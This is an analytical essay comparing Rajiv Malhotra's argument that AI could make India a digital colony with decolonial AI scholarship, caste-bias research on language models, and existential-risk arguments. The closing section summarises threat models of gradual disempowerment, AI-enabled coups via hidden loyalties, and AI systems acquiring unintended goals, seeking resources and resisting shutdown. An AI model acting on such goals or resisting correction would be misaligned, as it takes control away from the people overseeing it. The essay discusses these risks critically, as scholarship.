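# Rajiv Malhotra on AI and power, compared with decolonial AI scholarship and existential-risk arguments

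## Malhotra's argument that AI could make India a digital colony

Rajiv Malhotra is an Indian-American author who writes about India's place among the world's civilisations. Born in New Delhi in 1950, he studied physics and then, in the United States, computer science, specialising in artificial intelligence in the 1970s. After a corporate career, he founded and ran several IT companies. He left business in the early 1990s and set up the Infinity Foundation in Princeton, New Jersey, which has made more than 400 grants for research, education and community work, according to *Rajiv Malhotra A Brief Biography* on his website. Before writing about AI, he mainly criticised what he calls Western Universalism, the habit of treating the West's history and ideas as the standard for all humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds* (Rupa Publications, December 2020),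 he extended this criticism to technology and argued that AI could make India a digital colony of the United States and China.

Two larger groups of writers also connect AI with power. Scholars of decolonial AI use theories of coloniality, meaning patterns of power that outlast formal colonial rule, to criticise and redesign AI. People concerned with existential risk fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently strip humanity of control over its future. Malhotra starts instead with the fate of one nation. He also uses "AI" very broadly, to cover semiconductors, robotics, 5G, quantum computing and other technologies that AI drives forward, so "dependence on AI" in his sense can include relying on imported phones or weapons.

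### The five battlegrounds

Malhotra's battlegrounds are existing conflicts that, in his account, AI pushes out of balance. He begins with jobs. He expects AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and he thinks Indian forecasters miss this because they plug Indian statistics into Western industry reports. In *Why India Should Increase its AI Budget to Deter USA*, an excerpt from the book on his website, he says the new jobs would go to well-educated young people in places like Bengaluru and Silicon Valley, while the losses would fall on poorly schooled workers, many of them too far into a career to start another.

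This argument draws on Malhotra's complaint about the Indian software industry, which he compares in *Exporting manpower and importing technology* to a contractor who brings villagers from Bihar to a building site in Delhi. The villagers send money home and the contractor makes a quick profit, but the villagers own no part of what they build. Selling cheap programming to foreign clients works only while Indian wages stay low, and low wages drive the best engineers abroad. Arun Teja Polcumpally, who reviewed the book as a doctoral researcher at O.P. Jindal University, rejects the forecast of mass unemployment and expects new occupations to appear. A forbes.com columnist, whose review is on Malhotra's website, agrees with Malhotra, but neither reviewer offers data that would settle the question.

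Malhotra thinks China is using AI to leapfrog the United States, and he compares AI's role in China's rise to the industrial revolution's role in Britain's. He expects the two powers to compete for satellite states as well as with each other, because he thinks AI will weaken many smaller governments. He sees the threat to India as partly military, and imagines Pakistani soldiers carrying China's AI-based weapons.

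Malhotra introduces the term "moronization" in his discussion of the battle over psychology. He uses it to describe people handing memory, judgement and eventually choice to digital platforms. In his account, a system first learns how a user responds emotionally, then wins the user's trust, offers small and harmless advice, becomes a substitute for company, and finally steers the user towards whatever its developers want. He says users treat the platforms as deities (he writes of "Google-devata") and do not notice that their interests conflict with the supplier's.

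The fourth battleground is the self, where he sets "algorithm" against "being". He explains the contrast most fully in *A Dharma Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 essay published by AI and Faith. In the dharma traditions, by which he means Hinduism, Buddhism, Jainism and Sikhism, a person looks inward for fulfilment and learns to give up sensory gratification. He argues that virtual reality, wearable devices and eventually implants work against this, because they supply pleasure from outside and sometimes under someone else's control. AI also makes materialism, the view that mind is nothing more than physical processes, look increasingly like established fact, as engineers succeed by modelling perception and choice as computation and biologists describe organs as networks of algorithms.

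A program that predicts what someone will click on doesn't settle whether consciousness is fundamental, and Polcumpally notes that Malhotra thinks a machine can have human-like intelligence without consciousness or selfhood. Malhotra can therefore accept everything AI does without giving up his metaphysics, but he worries that other people will be persuaded to abandon theirs. The forbes.com columnist thought this was the weakest chapter in the book. A reader who agrees can still accept most of the argument about digital colonization, since a materialist has just as much reason to dislike foreign control.

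The fifth battleground is India itself, where the other four combine. Malhotra lists the country's weaknesses as overpopulation, unemployment, poor schools, imported weapons, and a military budget spent largely on manpower, with little left for research. He thinks India is fragile enough for hostile outsiders to divide it by caste, region and religion, a theme of his earlier books.

### From data to dependence

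The argument for digital colonization is a causal chain. Put together from the book's excerpts and his essays, it runs as follows:

1. India gives its data away. Ministries keep it in unconnected silos, foreign organisations that understand its value siphon some of it off, and ordinary users supply the rest through the services they use every day.
2. Foreign firms turn the data into property. Americans own most of the algorithms, databases and platforms, the hardware is mostly Chinese, and the owners are not legally accountable in India.
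3. The firms learn to predict Indians and then to influence them. Their systems profile habits, desires, loyalties and weaknesses, and their platforms decide whose messages spread.
4. Economic and political dependence follows. Indians buy back products made from their own data, build intellectual property for foreign employers, sell their start-ups to foreign giants, and conduct their politics on platforms that others control.

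Malhotra's favourite example of the first step is the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. In *AI & Its Social Impact*, he recalls briefing Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, on the danger of letting foreign organisations collect data there, and calls Adityanath's decision to go ahead "a serious blunder".

Malhotra's model for digital colonization is British rule in India. The East India Company began in 1600 as a modest private trader and ended up collecting taxes and running courts and armies. In *Digital Colonization*, Malhotra (2021) also argues that the British created Indology, the academic study of India, to map how Indians thought and how to manage different groups. Indian elites helped the British in this work, and he regards machine profiling as its latest form.

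That is why Malhotra puts so much of the blame on Indians. In a passage quoted on his website, he calls the country's new billionaires "the products of jugaad [makeshift improvisation] and selfishness" and accuses them of getting rich on cheap labour while China built its own technology. He blames politicians for weak data policy. In 2021 he asked why activists of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation, had ignored AI for ten years while presenting themselves as keepers of the nation. He also faults universities for using foreign platforms. Polcumpally thinks this last criticism is unfair because no Indian software worked as well and no regulation governed foreign software.

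### The remedies and the promised sequel

Malhotra models his proposal for data on rules for the drug industry. Companies used to patent the active molecules in plants that local communities used as medicine; later international rules let those communities claim a share. He wants the same treatment for data, as the raw material of algorithms, and would have offered the Kumbh Mela work to Indian universities by tender. It is less clear who would own the data. Polcumpally reads the book as making it the intellectual property of the individual, whose permission a firm would need each time, but Malhotra also calls data a national asset that officials must not give away. Only an individual right would let an Indian refuse to share data with the Indian state as well as with Google.

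Malhotra recommends the American system of organising research, which he saw as a student when he got a security clearance to attend Pentagon meetings with his professor. The US defence research agency, DARPA, funds and coordinates work in universities and leaves most manufacturing to private firms, while its Indian counterpart, the DRDO, ties its resources to making products. He thinks Chinese-style party control of research would not work in India and favours large grants and defence contracts.

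He also wants India to stop relying on culture. Malhotra argues that soft power depends on hard power, a lesson he draws from the epic Ramayana, in which Ram tries to persuade Ravana and has to fight him when persuasion fails. He points out that yoga's worldwide popularity gives India no leverage over anyone, and that a New York-based body is standardising yoga practice without reference to Indian traditions.

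According to a sympathetic review from the journal *Manushi*, reposted on Malhotra's website, he also wonders whether India could "install Vedic principles" in its society with the techniques China and the United States use to "gamify" theirs. The reviewer objects that this would mean enforcing a dogma, against the intellectual freedom on which dharma rests. More seriously, the suggestion is hard to reconcile with Malhotra's criticism of moronization. If moronization is wrong because it takes away people's agency, an Indian version is wrong too. If the problem is instead who controls it, the chapters on agency and selfhood are really about sovereignty.

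Malhotra closed the book by promising a sequel with "concrete ideas" for leapfrogging rivals by ten to twenty years, but it does not seem to have appeared. An anthology he edited with T.N. Sudarshan and Manogna Sastry came out in 2023 instead. The contents list of *The Power of Future Machines* (2024), on his website, includes a preface, conversations with him, essays by others on geopolitics, national security and free speech, and the Indian Army Training Command's discussion of the 2020 book. A reviewer for Organiser (2023) described the anthology as building on the earlier book's framework.

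Malhotra's later statements mostly repeat his diagnosis. The Infinity Foundation's *IF newsletter June 2025 quarter* (2026) summarises a talk in which he warned of a "digital caste system" run by a few technology owners, with India near the bottom because it supplies workers and owns little. He contrasted China's centralised, algorithm-based government with India's "fragmented democracy", and called for accountability from billionaires, a more active role for gurus and the RSS, and constitutional reform. These political proposals still do not explain how India would leapfrog its competitors.

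### Which links hold

Foreign ownership is the best-documented part of Malhotra's argument. Indians use American platforms on largely Chinese handsets, and Google bought the Indian AI start-ups Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs. Global evidence also supports him. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Shreya Joshi (2026) reports that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, dominate the leading models and their infrastructure, and cites a finding that the American chip designer Nvidia supplied processors for 52 percent of tracked AI infrastructure projects worldwide. But those projects are in countries as far apart as South Korea and Canada. If reliance on foreign AI makes a country a colony, nearly every country is one, and the term does not distinguish India from the rest.

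Malhotra's emphasis on data looks weaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts data as one of seven elements a country needs for AI, along with computing, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications. India could keep all its data at home and still lack the chips to use it. The forbes.com columnist also wrote in 2021 that developers can train more focused systems on less data.

Malhotra does not separate what is known about manipulation from what he suspects. Platforms profile users and sell advertisers the chance to influence them. They also choose which posts to remove, and he gives a plausible example of how this could cause harm that nobody intends. A system trained on Western texts could link the swastika, a sacred sign in India, with Nazism and remove posts containing it. His claim that AI platforms cause political upheaval in India, with their "strings" pulled from abroad,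 needs much more evidence. He would have to show how far targeting changes votes or starts riots, and that somebody directs it for a national purpose rather than for advertising revenue. In the published excerpts, he merely asserts both the effect and the purpose. He adds that people who hear they are surrendering psychological control usually dismiss the idea as a conspiracy theory, which may be true but is not evidence for the theory.

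Malhotra's claim about depopulation is conjecture. In passages that the *Manushi* reviewer quotes, he predicts that elites who no longer need workers will come to see the masses as "a parasitic liability" and argue for reducing their number, in "a digital genocide of sorts". The premise about redundant labour is serious, but the conclusion requires a plan and someone to carry it out, and the quoted passages identify neither.

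Reviewers have mostly not challenged this chain of reasoning. In *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, his review for *Business Standard*, Ajit Balakrishnan called Malhotra's view "worth a careful read" given his technical background. He largely summarised it, including the fear that Westerners will enhance themselves into "Human Version 2.0" and leave Indians in the position of today's animals. One argument he reports deserves more scrutiny than he gives it. Malhotra notes that the Chinese and Indian economies were about the same size in the 1980s ($191 billion and $186 billion) and that China's is now five times larger, and he attributes the difference to China's escape from prolonged foreign rule. But India had already been independent for more than thirty years by the 1980s. Colonial rule can explain the later gap only through some delayed effect, such as the borrowed Western frameworks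 that Malhotra thinks still constrain Indian elites, and he needs to prove that effect.

### Is India a decade behind?

Malhotra wrote in 2020 that India trailed China in AI by at least a decade. Most indicators since then show a wide gap. In the Deccan Chronicle, opposition politician Manish Tewari cited 2024 reports that China had filed over 38,000 generative AI patents, compared with 1,350 AI patents from India, and spent 2.41 percent of its GDP on research and development, compared with India's 0.64 percent. Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation says India has made notable progress in military AI over five years but is clearly behind both China and the United States.

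These figures can't be converted into years. Taken literally, a ten-year lag would put India in 2026 where China was in 2016, before large language models existed. But Indian companies are already building such models. Sarvam AI is developing its own, along with applications and infrastructure, according to NewKerala's *India Must Build Sovereign AI or Risk Becoming a 'Digital Colony'* (2026). So the claim is wrong about language models, probably because a latecomer can start from what others have published. It may well be fair as a rough description of accumulated research, money and patents.

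After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, the Indian government raised the annual budget of its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, from about $66 million to nearly $240 million, according to George Mason University. That is still modest by international standards, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the programme had prioritised computing and, to some extent, Indian-language models over data, talent and research. Malhotra had named talent and research as weaknesses.

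Malhotra's complaint that Indian intellectuals do not take the issue seriously is out of date. Amitabh Kant, then India's envoy to the G20, said "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China," as quoted in Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony*, and Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan also uses the phrase "digital colony". The debate now is about what India should build. In Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026), the engineer Vinod Dham disagrees with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, who favours smaller, specialised models. Dham insists that India must master foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others are built.

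Under a February 2026 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, Shreya Joshi reports, the Emirati group G42 will install an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India. Indian rules will govern it and require the data to stay in the country, which gives India the control over data that Malhotra asked for. But India still depends on Emirati money and American chips, so the deal falls short of full AI sovereignty, in which a country controls its own models, data and computing. Joshi considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations and recommends managed interdependence. Rajeev Srinivasan's *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026) also sets a more modest goal than leapfrogging, arguing that India need not win the model race so long as nobody can switch it off. A supercomputer that runs on American chips does not yet meet even that standard, because replacements and upgrades depend on the supplier's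 consent.

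## Where decolonial AI scholarship agrees with Malhotra and where it does not

Malhotra sees dependence on AI as a relation between countries, and thinks a country can end its dependence by building its own technology. Scholars of decolonial AI describe many of the same dependencies, but argue that colonial patterns of power can persist even when the technology changes owners.

### Coloniality, metropole and periphery

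The idea of coloniality comes largely from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In his account, colonial power works through control of four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. A country can expel its foreign rulers and still keep the hierarchies they set up in all four.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, brought this theory to AI researchers. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. *Decolonial AI* also borrows a model of metropoles, the centres that hold power and set norms, and peripheries, which depend on the centres and contest their authority. In this model, a metropole can be a government or a technology company, and a company's periphery includes ordinary consumers in rich countries.

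They group the harms of AI under three headings. Algorithmic oppression means automating the subordination of one social group to another, as when software used in American criminal justice learns from records of discriminatory policing. Algorithmic exploitation means taking advantage of people, often those already marginalised, to benefit the AI industry. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria (2015) and Kenya (2017) before using them in the United States and Britain, partly because data protection was weaker in the two African countries. That sequence fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted after both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. Algorithmic dispossession means regulation that concentrates power, assets or rights in a minority. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found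 that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented in the debate, so that richer countries were writing standards for everyone.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics in response:

- **Critical technical practice.** Engineers question their own assumptions about power and values while they build a system, instead of leaving this to an ethics review afterwards. The idea comes from the computer scientist Philip Agre.
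- **Reverse tutelage.** The centre learns from the periphery. People affected by a system for scoring toxic language, for instance, exposed its faults, and its developers documented improvements in later releases.
- **Political community.** People who live with a system gain ways to own it, contest it or have it withdrawn, with the help of groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African network of AI researchers.

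None of this obliges a company to act. A company can consult a community and then ignore it, which is one reason Malhotra's harder language about power has some appeal.

### Where the accounts meet

Malhotra and the decolonial scholars both treat data as something the powerful extract from the weak. Malhotra's website describes user data as the chief source of the platform companies' power and wealth, and Mohamed and colleagues draw on theorists of "data colonialism" who regard data as the raw material of a new economic expansion. Malhotra's comparison of Indian programmers to migrant building workers also resembles Mohamed and colleagues' account of "ghost workers", who label data for AI systems for very low pay, many of them in former colonies. Mohamed and colleagues add that this work also brings income and flexibility.

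Decolonial AI scholarship comes closest to Malhotra when Mohamed and colleagues quote a warning from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, as one possible scene of coloniality. Lee made very nearly Malhotra's argument in 2017, three years before Malhotra's book. He wrote that developing countries would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied most of their AI software, China or the United States, and "essentially become that country's economic dependent".

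They quote Lee when discussing who writes the rules, and their main example there involves India. At the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, Japan promoted a declaration, known as the Osaka Track, to ease the flow of data across borders. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, reported that the declaration was meant to legitimise negotiations on electronic commerce among a limited group of countries. The three countries wanted the whole World Trade Organization to discuss data and wanted to keep their freedom to make policy, according to Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy*. India also required companies to store some data within the country. Its foreign secretary called data a "new form of wealth", according to Business Standard's *Data 'new form of wealth'*.

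Mohamed and colleagues take the refusal as evidence that the declaration did not represent developing countries' interests. But Palit (2019) argues in *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20* that India gave up a chance to shape the rules in its own favour. Whether staying out was wise depends on whether India could have changed the text from within, and neither source shows whether it could have.

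Decolonial AI scholars and Malhotra also both oppose treating Western ideas as universal. One of the approaches to decolonisation that Mohamed and colleagues describe rejects imitation of the West and puts other histories and ways of knowing at the centre. Malhotra has urged something close to this for decades.

### Who is colonised, and by whom

The sociologist Kushang Mishra, in *Data as a national asset* (2024), views India's stand at Osaka much less favourably. He argues that the Indian government opposes foreign control of data but doesn't question the idea that data is there to be mined. A 2019 draft e-commerce policy compared India's data to an Indian coal mine, on which foreigners have no claim. For the scholars Mishra follows, that comparison is already colonial because it treats people's lives as an unclaimed deposit, much as colonisers treated inhabited land as empty.

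Malhotra also calls data "national assets", so the objection applies to him. His proposal to give communities a share of the proceeds would make the extraction fairer but not stop it. Mishra cites the Indian psychologist Ashis Nandy, who thought the most dangerous effect of colonialism was to tempt the colonised into fighting within limits set by their rulers. Malhotra says something similar about Indian elites and their Western frameworks, yet his own programme includes an Indian version of DARPA. He could answer that wanting power is not a Western idea, since he finds it in the Ramayana.

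The two sides also differ over who the victims are. For Malhotra, the victim is India, as a nation and a civilisation, while Mohamed and colleagues are concerned with marginalised groups wherever they live. Their cases include Māori families whom New Zealand's government singled out for predictive child-welfare software, and New Orleans residents whom police targeted, without public approval, using tools from the data company Palantir. Their account places a Black family in New Orleans in the periphery, even though the family lives in what Malhotra treats as the colonising country.

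Malhotra and Mishra also disagree about the colonisers. Mishra's chief example of a domestic coloniser is the conglomerate Reliance. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, has compared data colonisation to the older kind and demanded that Indians own India's data. In April 2020 Meta bought 10 percent of Reliance's telecoms business, Jio, which then linked its shopping service to Meta's WhatsApp. Malhotra blames Indian billionaires for failing to build technology, while Mishra argues that if they succeeded, they would exploit Indians just as foreign firms do.

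Aadhaar, India's national identity system, illustrates the disagreement. It links a twelve-digit number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and covers more than 1.2 billion people. According to the Jackson School of International Studies, the government set it up in 2009 to get welfare payments past fraud, black markets and bureaucracy. Mohamed and colleagues list it among systems that have raised human rights concerns, alongside CMAPS, a predictive policing system in Delhi, but they only cite other people's research on the two systems and do not demonstrate harm themselves. Mishra adds that the agency behind Aadhaar had no statutory basis until 2016, drew many of its architects from private companies, and relied on private agencies to enrol people.

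Those architects thought they were resisting colonisation. Nandan Nilekani, the agency's first head, warned that concentrating user data in a few platforms could subject India to a new form of colonisation, and argued for giving users control, according to domain-b's *Nilekani warns against data concentration in few hands* (2017). Vivek Raghavan, the Sarvam co-founder who fears a "digital colony", was Aadhaar's chief product manager.

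Malhotra does not seem to have published a view of Aadhaar, and the excerpt from his book on digital colonization does not mention it. His writing suggests reasons both to support it and to oppose it. He complains that ministries keep their data in disconnected silos, which a common identity number would help to connect. He also objects to psychological profiling, which connected records make easier. He does not say whether he would object to an Indian agency doing this profiling, the question that most separates him from the decolonial scholars.

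Mohamed and colleagues warn that the metropole-periphery model can reduce people's experience to crude binaries such as "West and the rest", which they call a limitation of decolonial theory itself. The warning applies only partly to Malhotra, who counts China as a coloniser, blames Indians for much of their own predicament, and expects AI to create new haves and have-nots inside India. But his discussion of digital colonization treats caste and religion mainly as divisions that outsiders can widen. Caste was an injustice to Dalits, the people at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, long before any foreign company arrived. Mishra therefore argues that caste and gender, as well as nationality, determine who is colonised.

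### National strength or shared power

Malhotra could reasonably reply that a community cannot govern technology it does not have. If a foreign supplier owns the chips, the model and the servers, it can change the terms or leave, regardless of what a citizens' panel in Lucknow decides. Only a state or a very large company can pay for the technology that such a panel would govern.

Decolonial scholars accept part of this. Mohamed and colleagues support local AI development in developing countries and want policymakers to ask who owns critical data infrastructure. But they reject the idea that national ownership amounts to popular control. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a study of opinion in universities, industry and government, also criticises measuring a country by its distance from the leaders. It acknowledges shortages of processors and trained teachers, but argues that racing to catch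 up means training students for global labour markets, where some may end up labelling data for foreign systems. Malhotra measures India this way when he says it is a decade behind China. The objection is fair about priorities, but it doesn't solve the shortage of processors.

There is evidence that the capacity to build AI would not automatically bring accountability. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) draws on evaluations of AI systems across the Global South. Recurring faults included models that scored populations absent from their training data, and accuracy claims that did not hold up once evaluators accounted for how common the predicted condition was. (If one person in a hundred has a disease, a program that clears everybody is 99 percent accurate but misses every case.) The study attributes these faults more to a lack of funding than to a lack of skill, because nobody is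 required or paid to check deployed systems. An Indian-built system would face the same problem.

Working alternatives exist on a small scale. Mishra describes JalJeevika, an Indian non-profit that builds advisory services for fish farmers and trains local residents to collect the data and explain the contracts. He also points to Māori data sovereignty, which treats data as a treasure that needs guardians and that no single body can own. *Open Veins* is about audits by specialists, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) brings teachers in Hawaiʻi into the design of auditing tools. None of these projects could train a large language model, but they show how communities might govern one supplied by somebody else.

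### Varshney's use of Hindu philosophy

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023, revised 2024), IBM researcher Kush Varshney offers a way to combine borrowed models with local control. The paper is about alignment, the work of making an AI system follow intended goals and values. Varshney argues that earlier decolonial work on AI covered extraction, surveillance and other abuses but neglected moral absolutism, the assumption that one set of values is right for everybody.

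Varshney finds this absolutism in three places. Companies that offer a model only through their own servers keep communities from changing its values. They base their principles on Western moral theories, in which certain actions, outcomes or virtues are universally right. They express those principles as explicit instructions, which leaves out traditions that teach morality through stories, ritual or dance. Varshney also questions the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, asking to whom a model should be helpful or harmless, and in what way it should be honest.

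His alternative comes from a distinction in Hindu thought. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers the duties everyone shares, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier can believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor who values truth may lie to spare a patient a shock.

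Varshney derives four requirements from this. Developers must be able to tune the model for their community; values must come from the communities where it will operate; people must be able to express those values in forms other than commandments; and the whole process must be affordable. The last requirement matters because free access to knowledge is worth little if people can't afford to use it. Varshney illustrates this with Ekalavya, a tribal youth in the Mahabharata who teaches himself archery before a statue of the royal instructor Droṇa. Droṇa then demands his right thumb as the fee.

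The technology he recommends is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model contains large matrices of numbers, called weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are only eight numbers wide, the correction has 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. A community could afford to train a correction that small. Varshney imagines an open library of these corrections and a program that chooses one or more to suit the situation and learns from the results. When he wrote, researchers had demonstrated such a program in other AI systems but not in language models. He also concedes that nobody has benchmarks for harms specific to one context.

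Part of the scheme already works. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, trained Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Kiswahili to answer local questions on health and farming. This weakens Malhotra's reply, since Jacaranda has technology it can govern without a national AI industry. But Jacaranda depended on Meta choosing to publish the model, and it has no say in whether Meta publishes the next one.

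Openness also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards. Varshney cites a 2023 judgement that open models add negligible risk, and calls the case for tighter controls paternalistic. But that judgement concerned much weaker models than today's, and the charge of paternalism doesn't apply when someone removes the safeguards to hurt others.

Varshney and Malhotra both think Western thought is wrongly presented as universal, and both look to dharma for an alternative. Varshney, however, calls his Hinduism "in no way political" and explicitly rejects Hindutva. He wants many communities, Hindu or not, to put their own values into AI. He values Hindu philosophy because it tolerates contradiction and has no single authoritative book. His argument does not depend on civilisational rivalry or a strong Indian state. Malhotra, by contrast, is reportedly interested in using AI to install Vedic principles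 in society.

The word "community" is the weak point. Viśeṣa-dharma assigns duties partly by station and family, and people have long defended caste in those terms. Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits and tribal people, and endorses the view that caste can be separated from Hinduism. But if a model takes its values from whoever speaks for a village, it may take them from the village's dominant caste, and a universal rule against discrimination is then Dalits' best protection.

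### Caste in language models

Recent research suggests that language models acquire caste bias without anyone intending it. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters with census figures. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the "General" castes, those outside the official categories of disadvantage, appeared 54 percentage points more often than their share of the population. The smallest gap, in Odisha, was 34 points.

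Asking for "another" story helped inconsistently. In the birth stories, it pushed the General castes below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha but left them over-represented in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Hindus were over-represented in every state at first, and in three of the states they remained so whatever the prompt. Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which a group with a modest majority in the training text takes up nearly all of the output. They could not inspect that text, so this remains a hypothesis.

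Newer models show less open prejudice than hidden prejudice. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with questions that the text gave no basis for answering, so the correct answer was "unknown". The questions indicated a group through a cue, such as the sacred thread that Brahmins wear, instead of naming it. In models with downloadable weights, bias was more than six times higher with cues than with explicit labels, and caste produced the worst results of the six categories. Putting worked examples in the prompt cut hidden bias by 79 percent overall, but caste bias was still four times that of any other category. Only ten annotators in India checked the caste cues, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) also found consistent bias in several leading models against Dalits and Shudras, the lowest of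 the four traditional caste orders.

Caste bias in AI models affects the people who use them. Christopher, in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, describes a Dalit sociologist, Dhiraj Singha, who asked ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application and got it back with his surname changed to Sharma, a high-caste name. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), David Sathuluri reports that Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" when rewriting a researcher's self-description, while Grok tended to keep it. Grok also chose a surname associated with Dalit sanitation workers for someone clearing human waste by hand, a practice India has outlawed. Sathuluri used only a few prompts, and some of the answers are weak evidence of bias, such as naming a sewage cleaner Rajesh Kumar, which is a very common name.

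Decolonial scholars can fit these results into a wider pattern. *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a small study of four chatbots, found racial hierarchies in stories about people with different names, and Western assumptions in answers about development. Malhotra would recognise the Western assumptions. The caste findings fit his account less well, because they show American models repeating an Indian hierarchy.

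Indian ownership of AI models would not necessarily remove caste bias. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, presents a method for steering a model away from caste bias as it generates text. The method reduced bias in several models, including OpenHathi, a Hindi model that Sarvam built on the American model Llama 2. The study also found a pronounced skew towards dominant castes in China's DeepSeek V3, so Malhotra could not blame the problem on American models alone. Sathuluri notes that India has no binding requirement to test AI systems for caste bias, and wants Dalit and other marginalised-caste scholars to help design such tests. India could require these tests now for foreign and domestic models, without waiting to build its own.

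## How Malhotra's fears differ from existential-risk arguments

Malhotra and the decolonial scholars disagree about who is colonised, but both assume that some company or government controls the AI. Some people who worry about existential risk also fear a tyrant who controls AI, but others fear that eventually nobody will control it.

### Where Malhotra comes close

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the argument most like Malhotra's in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

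1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to adopt the substitute, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them, and voting and consumer spending lose their force.
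5. Losses in one area spread to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the law, for example. Eventually people can't regain their influence.

This process can happen without anyone planning it or any machine rebelling. Malhotra describes parts of it in passages from his 2020 book that readers have collected in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*. He writes that "knowledge, authority and agency are being transferred from humans to machines", and complains that economists ignore that robots "do not pay taxes or buy houses". Kulveit and colleagues also worry about taxes. They compare a state funded by AI to one that is funded by oil and can neglect its citizens.

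But Malhotra thinks the agency Indian users lose goes to AI's American and Chinese owners. Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners to lose their influence too, because they must hand more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. If they are right, Indian ownership would not protect Indians from this loss, and automating quickly to catch up with China would make it worse. The fourth step is the most doubtful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they keep their votes and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work.

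Malhotra's fear of concentrated power has a counterpart in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Anyone who seizes a state needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI could do those jobs instead, allowing a very small group to take power without persuading anyone else to join. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey only him, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army later adopts, or a few people could keep the most powerful tools for cyberattack and military planning to themselves.

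According to a news report on his website, Rajiv Malhotra expects an "unprecedented concentration of wealth and power". He also borrows the phrase "bloodless coup from above" from the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who uses it for companies' capture of personal data. His comparison with the East India Company is closer to a real coup, since a private firm came to govern a country. But the Company's army was mostly Indian, and when many of its soldiers mutinied in 1857, the Company lost control of much of north India. The British Crown took over from the Company the next year. Davidson and colleagues fear a ruler whose army cannot mutiny, which makes their scenario worse than Malhotra's historical example.

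Their argument also applies to an Indian government. They want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from monopolising powerful systems. The Indian version of DARPA that Malhotra proposes would need the same protections, but he doesn't discuss them.

### An AI system that escapes control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the best-known argument for extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

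1. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers.
2. A system can therefore perform well in training while acquiring goals that nobody intended. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners that supply none.
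3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system will tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.
4. A system far more capable than humans would win a conflict with them, and they would not get a second try.
5. Few of the goals it might have would require keeping humans alive.

Critics usually dispute the second and fourth steps. They argue that training may produce goals that are good enough, or that developers may discover and fix the problem in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fix that works on a system too weak to escape may fail on one that can escape.

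Malhotra accepts something like the first step in existential-risk arguments. In a 2021 book discussion, which Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya excerpted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, he said that nobody can fully explain how a learning algorithm reaches its decisions, and that its behaviour changes as new data arrives. He compared the algorithm to a child shaped by parents, school, friends and the media. But he was asking who is legally liable when a self-driving car kills someone, not what goals the algorithm might have.

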